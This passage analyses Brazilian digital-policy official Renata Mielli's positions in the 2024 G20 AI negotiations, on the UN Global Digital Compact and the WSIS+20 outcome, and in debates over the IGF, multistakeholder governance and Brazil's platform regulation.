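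Paragraph 21 includes technology transfer in one phrase, "voluntary technology transfer and knowledge sharing, on mutually agreed terms". "Voluntary" means that no government or company has to share anything. "Mutually agreed terms" means that the owner can still negotiate a price and conditions. The paragraph therefore gives developing countries no new claim to patented systems.

Brazil secured a mention of technology transfer but no obligation to provide it, however Mielli's remark is read. She may have meant that technology transfer was hardly included, which is consistent with the wording, or that it was nearly left out. The second reading is plausible given the Chinese and American disagreements she mentioned earlier, but she never said what they were about.

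There is a practical case for the weaker wording. Private companies own much of the technology, and many governments would not sign a text that seemed to force those companies to give it up. But under this wording, the countries with the least to offer in a negotiation depend most on the owners' goodwill.

### The São Luís Declaration

Four of the G20's engagement groups, through which outside organisations advise governments, wanted the G20 to do more. The groups for civil society (C20), labour (L20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) launched a joint text on AI in the same week as the final negotiations. They named it the *São Luís Declaration*, after the city that had hosted the June meetings (T20 Brasil, 2024).

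Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2024) explain its demands in *Transformação Digital Inclusiva*. The groups wanted the public interest, rather than private or purely economic interests, to guide the use of data and AI. They wanted developers to publish the capabilities and limits of advanced models, along with assessments of their effects on human rights. They also wanted workers to keep the right to collective bargaining and have a say in how AI is developed. Finally, they asked for tools against AI-enabled violence towards women, and for G20 countries to share methods of measuring AI's environmental impact, including its energy and water use.

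Bioni and colleagues conclude that the Maceió and Rio declarations reflected these ideas "to a certain extent". Bioni and Pigatto helped lead the T20 task force on digital transformation, so they were judging their own side's success, but the Maceió text supports their cautious wording. Ministers called for representative data, and annex 3 encourages companies to publish human rights checks, though only on information integrity. The ministers mentioned online harm to women without naming AI-enabled violence, and they left out collective bargaining and AI's energy and water use.

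The groups launched the São Luís Declaration on 10 September, the day before the negotiators' last session ended, so late changes to the ministers' text were unlikely. The groups' members had, however, been debating the same subjects since at least June. In paragraph 25, the ministers took note of the engagement groups' contributions and named six groups, "among others". The list includes B20, the business group, but not L20, the labour group that co-wrote the São Luís Declaration.

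### After Maceió

Mielli told the Associated Press that she hoped the leaders' declaration would refer to the work on AI and that South Africa, the next president, would continue it. The leaders approved the declaration by consensus in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November, according to G20 Brasil (2024).

The G20 leaders gave AI two paragraphs. Bioni and colleagues found that these supported the UN's role in international cooperation, capacity building in poorer countries, and ethical use in line with UNESCO's recommendation. The leaders also addressed AI's effects on the labour market and on women, two of the São Luís groups' main concerns. *The role of social participation in the inclusion of Artificial Intelligence in...* (Blanchet, 2024) lists transparency, explainability, non-discrimination and data protection among the principles they reaffirmed. The first part of Mielli's hope was therefore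 largely fulfilled in substance. Her ministry cannot take sole credit, since unions and civil-society groups had pressed for the passages on work.

The second part was a safe prediction because ministers, in paragraph 26 of the Maceió declaration, had already welcomed South Africa's plans to work on AI. In 2025, South Africa created a separate AI task force and, in the Digital Economy Working Group, focused on equality and access to data.

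Information integrity was less secure, because paragraph 26 does not list it among South Africa's plans. But Jim Paterson, who represented South Africa at the session with Martinez in July 2025, said his country had continued Brazil's work and extended it to deepfakes and generative AI. Martinez thought the G20 talks had also helped get the subject into the Global Digital Compact, though he acknowledged that the OECD and the UN's communications department had been pressing for it too. The G20's own influence is therefore hard to isolate.

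Martinez also mentioned the climate initiative, by then based at UNESCO, as a way around the G20's limits on discussing finance. A fund at UNESCO could support work that the working group had no mandate to raise money for.

Some participants in that session worried that the emphasis on development would fade once richer countries held the presidency again. Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa led the G20 in turn from 2022 to 2025. The United States, one of the countries Mielli had named when she spoke of disagreements over AI, took over for 2026.

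## Mielli's positions on the Global Digital Compact and AI governance

Mielli was not one of Brazil's negotiators on the Global Digital Compact. UN member states wrote it in New York, so CGI.br had to try to influence them from outside the negotiations.

### CGI.br's attempts to influence the Compact

CGI.br answered the UN's call for written contributions with *Inputs to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The document is dated 28 April, four weeks after Mielli's first meeting as coordinator. She later said it grew out of the committee's working group on platform regulation, so it is better evidence of CGI.br's established positions than of her own.

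CGI.br wanted the IGF to be the main place for discussing and implementing the Compact. The forum could, for instance, keep assessing how far countries had met the Compact's goals, with help from national and regional IGFs. The committee also suggested making the IGF permanent, with enough staff and money, and asked the UN not to pre-empt the WSIS+20 review.

Its proposals on AI were more general. It called for all sectors to debate how people develop and use AI, and for developers to build ethics, privacy and security into their systems from the start. It did not propose a new UN body on AI.

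CGI.br's next contribution was the NETmundial+10 statement, which it decided to send to the UN in May 2024, after the deadline. It then tried to register for the Summit of the Future, where states were due to adopt the Compact. According to the minutes of 25 October 2024 (CGI.br), Mielli told the councillors that the attempt had failed because the committee is not a legal entity in its own right. It therefore did not fit the categories for registration, even with the support of Brazil's diplomats. SECOM attended for the government, and Mielli invited João Brant, its secretary for digital policy, to explain what had happened.

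Brant described the process as largely closed. Sweden and Zambia led the talks, together with the office of Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on technology. States had little time between drafts. Brant said the Brazilian government had discussed particular points but could not contribute much to the text as a whole. Mielli added that Brazil had taken part through the G77, a coalition of developing countries.

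If the government itself had so little influence, any resemblance between the Compact and CGI.br's proposals is weak evidence that the negotiators used them. Other supporters of the IGF wanted much the same things.

### What NETmundial+10 asked of the UN

Participants in NETmundial+10 made three main requests. They asked the UN to monitor the Compact through existing bodies wherever it could strengthen them, rather than create new ones. They wanted the IGF to follow up on the Compact alongside UN agencies and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, where governments review progress since the World Summit. They also asked the UN to renew the IGF for at least ten years.

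States dealt with these matters in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* and again, fifteen months later, in the WSIS+20 text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025):

| Request | Compact, September 2024 | WSIS+20 outcome, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen existing bodies before creating new ones | States promised to build on existing forums, but also planned a new UN digital office, an AI panel, an AI dialogue and a separate review of the Compact | States noted the new office and the work on the AI bodies, and called for less duplication |
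| Follow up the Compact through the IGF | The IGF contributes, along with several other bodies | The IGF reports its results to UN bodies, which should take them into account |
| Renew the IGF for at least ten years | States pledged support but did not decide on its mandate | States made the IGF permanent |

The AI panel does not clearly contradict the request about new bodies. The participants were writing about monitoring the Compact. Strengthening the IGF would also not have produced a scientific panel, because the IGF is a place for debate. The AI dialogue overlaps more with the IGF, which had discussed AI for years. The separate review is hardest to reconcile with the request, because the UN already had a process for reviewing digital commitments.

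States divided the Compact's follow-up among many bodies. They asked the secretary-general to map progress and gave roles to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the Economic and Social Council and the Human Rights Council. The IGF is one of several contributors to a high-level review of the Compact, due in the General Assembly session that opens in 2027. This role is much smaller than the central one that CGI.br and NETmundial+10 had proposed.

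However, states went further than NETmundial+10 had asked by making the IGF permanent. The forum had operated on temporary mandates, which the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. CGI.br had suggested permanence in 2023, but CADE attributes the decision to broad support among member states.

Making the mandate permanent did not settle how it would be funded. States promised "appropriate staffing and resources", subject to the UN's budget procedures, and invited the secretary-general to propose sustainable funding. *Processo de Revisão WSIS+20 e “Zero Draft”* (2025), CGI.br's recommendations on an early draft of the text, had covered both the mandate and its financing.

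In the agreed UN text, states also took note of the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines as a contribution to stronger internet governance. In UN usage, "take note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and the guidelines remained non-binding.

States and the São Paulo participants still differed over what role each group should have. The participants wanted each sector's role to depend on the issue, and warned against excluding people because of "an outdated categorization". In both the Compact and the WSIS+20 outcome, states kept the older formula under which each group acts in its "respective roles and responsibilities". They also reaffirmed the Tunis text, which reserves authority over public policy for governments.

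CGI.br gained better access to the final WSIS+20 meeting than it had to the Summit of the Future. Insper's *Rodolfo Avelino integra delegação brasileira em revisão histórica da sociedade da informação* reports that Rodolfo Avelino, a civil-society councillor, and other members of the committee joined Brazil's delegation in New York at the foreign ministry's invitation. However, the committee did not have its own place at the meeting.

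### The UN's AI panel and dialogue

In the Compact, states agreed to govern AI in the public interest, with equal representation for all countries and meaningful participation by other groups. The whole agreement covers only non-military matters. States also promised to help developing countries build, use and govern AI, and asked the secretary-general to propose voluntary ways to fund this.

The Global Digital Compact also provided for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would assess AI's effects, risks and opportunities. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance would bring governments and other groups together alongside existing UN meetings.

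The UN General Assembly set out the details a year later in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025. An earlier draft had provided for negotiations on a declaration about priorities for international AI governance. Under the adopted version, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, will instead only consult governments in search of "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes this as the most significant change from the draft.

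Both bodies were at work by mid-2026. The panel, which has 40 independent experts and reports every year, presented its first report at the opening dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and warned that current safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. At the dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities.

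Some of the dialogue's subjects match Mielli's concerns in the G20, including AI's cultural and linguistic effects, open-source AI and unequal access to the technology. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil-society groups, points out that the dialogue makes no binding decisions. Its co-chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate, so the summary has less political weight. The co-chairs can at least record disagreements that governments would remove from a consensus text.

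Global Partners Digital rates the dialogue as "partly open" to civil society, because groups have to register for each session and face moderate barriers to taking part. Two UN agencies run it jointly with the new digital office and the secretary-general's office. The IGF secretariat is not among the organisers, so AI now has a UN forum separate from the IGF, which NETmundial+10 had wanted to strengthen.

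### Mielli's assessment of October 2024

Mielli gave her view of the Compact on 25 October 2024, a month after its adoption and before either AI body existed. She called the final version very positive, although states had weakened parts of it over several revisions. Having taken part in the G20 talks, she found it surprisingly advanced for the international circumstances. She also thought it took a narrower view of global digital governance than the NETmundial+10 statement, which recognised the IGF's importance but also the need to improve it.

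The two texts support her comparison with the G20. In the Compact, states called for "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". Mielli had raised this problem in February, but G20 ministers left it out of their paragraphs on AI. States also called for human oversight of AI in general, and for work on its effects on jobs and the environment. They mentioned technology transfer several times, but always on the same "mutually agreed terms" as in the Maceió declaration.

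She criticizes the Compact's approach to governance more than its choice of subjects. It covers far more subjects than the NETmundial+10 statement, from connecting schools to sharing data across borders. But for the IGF, states promised only general support, wider participation and voluntary funding. The São Paulo participants had also wanted new working methods and practical results, such as policy recommendations and pilot projects. States adopted some of these ideas in the WSIS+20 outcome, asking the forum to use innovative methods and report its results to other UN bodies.

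Brant thought the Compact was very close to the NETmundial+10 statement. Both favour human rights, inclusion and participation by all sectors, but they differ more on institutions. The São Paulo participants had wanted the IGF to provide much of the coordination of digital policy, while the Compact gave the secretary-general's office a coordinating role. Brant considered that role positive and necessary because for twenty years the world had lacked firmer ways to commit countries to a shared agenda.

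Brant's case for a central office is reasonable, because the IGF cannot make decisions and governments can ignore its debates. But a central UN office cannot compel governments either, and it may give companies, campaigners and engineers less influence than they have at the IGF.

Bia Barbosa, a civil-society councillor, questioned whether governments would put the Compact into practice. She saw it as a significant advance, but so positive that it would be difficult to carry out, like many international agreements that countries treat as ideals. Its wording gives her reason for doubt, since states promised to implement it while "respecting national policies and priorities", and organisations outside government can choose whether to endorse it.

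Barbosa nevertheless wanted to use the Compact to press for change in Brazil, and asked Brant how far the government would adopt it as a guide. Brant saw it as an important reference but said Brazil was unprepared. For example, states had called for data rules that work across borders, but he said Brazil's efforts on this were too fragmented to offer a full response.

Percival Henriques, another civil-society councillor, thought the Compact exceeded expectations but warned against treating it as a definitive solution. He believed the decisive disputes take place behind the scenes, often in technical forums. He also noted that government members frequently represented CGI.br abroad, and he wanted the committee to take part more directly. Mielli holds a government seat, so the remark applied to her too, though he did not name her.

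### Should AI, data and the internet be one discussion?

Mielli argued that AI, data governance and the internet were connected and that governments should approach them with the same logic. She warned that discussing each subject separately could fragment the agendas. She pointed out that NETmundial+10 had agreed to address both internet governance and digital processes.

There are practical reasons to agree with her. Companies train AI systems on data and deliver many of them over the internet, so a decision in one field can affect the others. Separate meetings also take time and money, and the São Paulo participants had noted that people from developing countries find it especially hard to follow several processes at once.

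Henriques objected that the internet is one part of a much wider digital world. He said that progress in regulating platforms did not necessarily affect internet regulation, because networks and the services that run on them belong to different categories. He feared that confusing the two would damage the multistakeholder governance on which the internet depends. He also thought some digital subjects were outside CGI.br's responsibility.

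The difference matters when governments choose a remedy. A law could require a social network to label AI-generated videos without changing how the internet works. Ordering network operators to block the whole site would affect the network and every lawful use of the site.

Other councillors supported a wider discussion. James Görgen, who represented the development and industry ministry, wanted CGI.br to look at the whole digital ecosystem, because particular groups had too much influence over internet governance. Henrique Faulhaber, from the business side, worried that if the UN defined internet governance as a narrow technical subject, it might confine the IGF to that subject and discuss everything else elsewhere.

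Mielli did not propose a single set of rules, so she and Henriques could both be right if governments discuss the subjects together but write separate rules for them. Her approach still needs a way to decide which questions belong to internet governance, and Henriques wanted CGI.br to make that boundary clear.

The UN has since moved further towards separate discussions. AI has its panel and dialogue, and a working group of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development deals with data. But Faulhaber's worry has proved only partly justified, because states confirmed in the WSIS+20 outcome that the IGF can discuss "emerging issues" and new technologies.

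UN agencies had set up a joint working group on AI in 2020, and Mozart Tenório, from Brazil's telecommunications regulator, had suggested watching which process would last. Eugênio Vargas Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat, replied that the group's job was to coordinate agencies whose work overlapped and that it needed no immediate action. In the WSIS+20 outcome, states linked the two processes by asking the group to report on AI training to the first global dialogue.

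### The opposition between multilateral and multistakeholder

Mielli also argued that people often use the opposition between multilateral and multistakeholder processes for purposes other than improving them. The minutes record no examples, but a government could, for example, invoke sovereignty to keep its critics out of a meeting, or a company could demand more consultation to delay a law that would cost it money.

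Her point fits the NETmundial+10 statement, in which participants asked states to open up multilateral talks without giving up their power to decide. Negotiators could publish a timetable, show when outsiders may comment, and explain how they used each contribution, while states would still adopt the final text.

The case against Mielli's argument is that the distinction reflects a real difference in power, so people who expect to be excluded have good reason to insist on it. Her own committee could not register for the Summit of the Future, while states with no comparable body at home could vote. Henriques said that governments had not fully absorbed the multistakeholder approach, and that this caused tension and exclusion. He wanted to preserve the approach without simplifying it.

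The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about motives than as a reason to drop the distinction. Under the WSIS+20 outcome, the IGF is to develop a dialogue among governments in which all other groups can take part. This could bring more governments into an open forum, or it could give them a privileged position there. The result will depend on who sets the agenda and who may speak.

Mielli reports that at the IGF in Riyadh in December 2024 she spoke in sessions on digital sovereignty, the future of the IGF, openness in AI and the governance of emerging technologies (Mielli). She also used the NETmundial+10 documents in discussions of WSIS+20 and the Compact with governments, companies and civil society. Digital Watch's *Revamping Decision-Making in Digital Governance and the WSIS Framework* covers a panel on gaps in digital governance that she moderated in July 2025.

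CGI.br had meanwhile approved her proposal to compare the World Summit texts, the Compact and the NETmundial+10 statement, and to hold a public debate on WSIS+20 in early 2025. Brant welcomed the plan but said the government would decide how to prepare Brazil's official position.

### Brazil's position abroad and its laws at home

Barbosa told the October meeting that Brazil spoke more strongly about digital policy abroad than it acted at home. Mielli acknowledged the problem, recalling that the councillors had already discussed the contrast between President Lula's international calls to regulate large platforms and the lack of a matching effort to pass a law in Brazil. She also defended the government's record, citing its policies on information integrity and AI, and her ministry's attempts to turn Brazil from a consumer of technology into an investor in it.

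The lack of such a law had already affected CGI.br's work. After severe floods in Rio Grande do Sul state in May 2024, false reports made some people reluctant to donate. Mielli proposed a meeting of platforms, researchers, civil society, legislators and the federal and state governments to agree on recommendations for such crises. According to the minutes of 17 May (CGI.br), she said that only legislation and executive action could deal with disinformation effectively. CGI.br would try to reduce the harm in the meantime, but it had no power to regulate or inspect the platforms.

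Brant agreed with Barbosa's diagnosis and blamed the difficulty of reaching consensus in Congress. This is partly fair, since a president who calls for regulation in a speech still needs a majority to pass it, but it does not address Mielli's remark about a lack of effort.

Some councillors and guests also blamed poor coordination within the government. Vargas Garcia said that the G20 presidency had forced the foreign ministry to bring other ministries together and agree on common positions. He wanted this coordination to be permanent and thought Brazil could develop a foreign policy strategy for digital issues within one or two years. Faulhaber pointed to a proposal by the Conselhão, a council that advises the president, for coordinating digital policy.

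Better coordination might make a bill clearer, but it would not win the votes needed to pass it. In her later interview with Jeronymo, Mielli still called for a comprehensive law on platforms.
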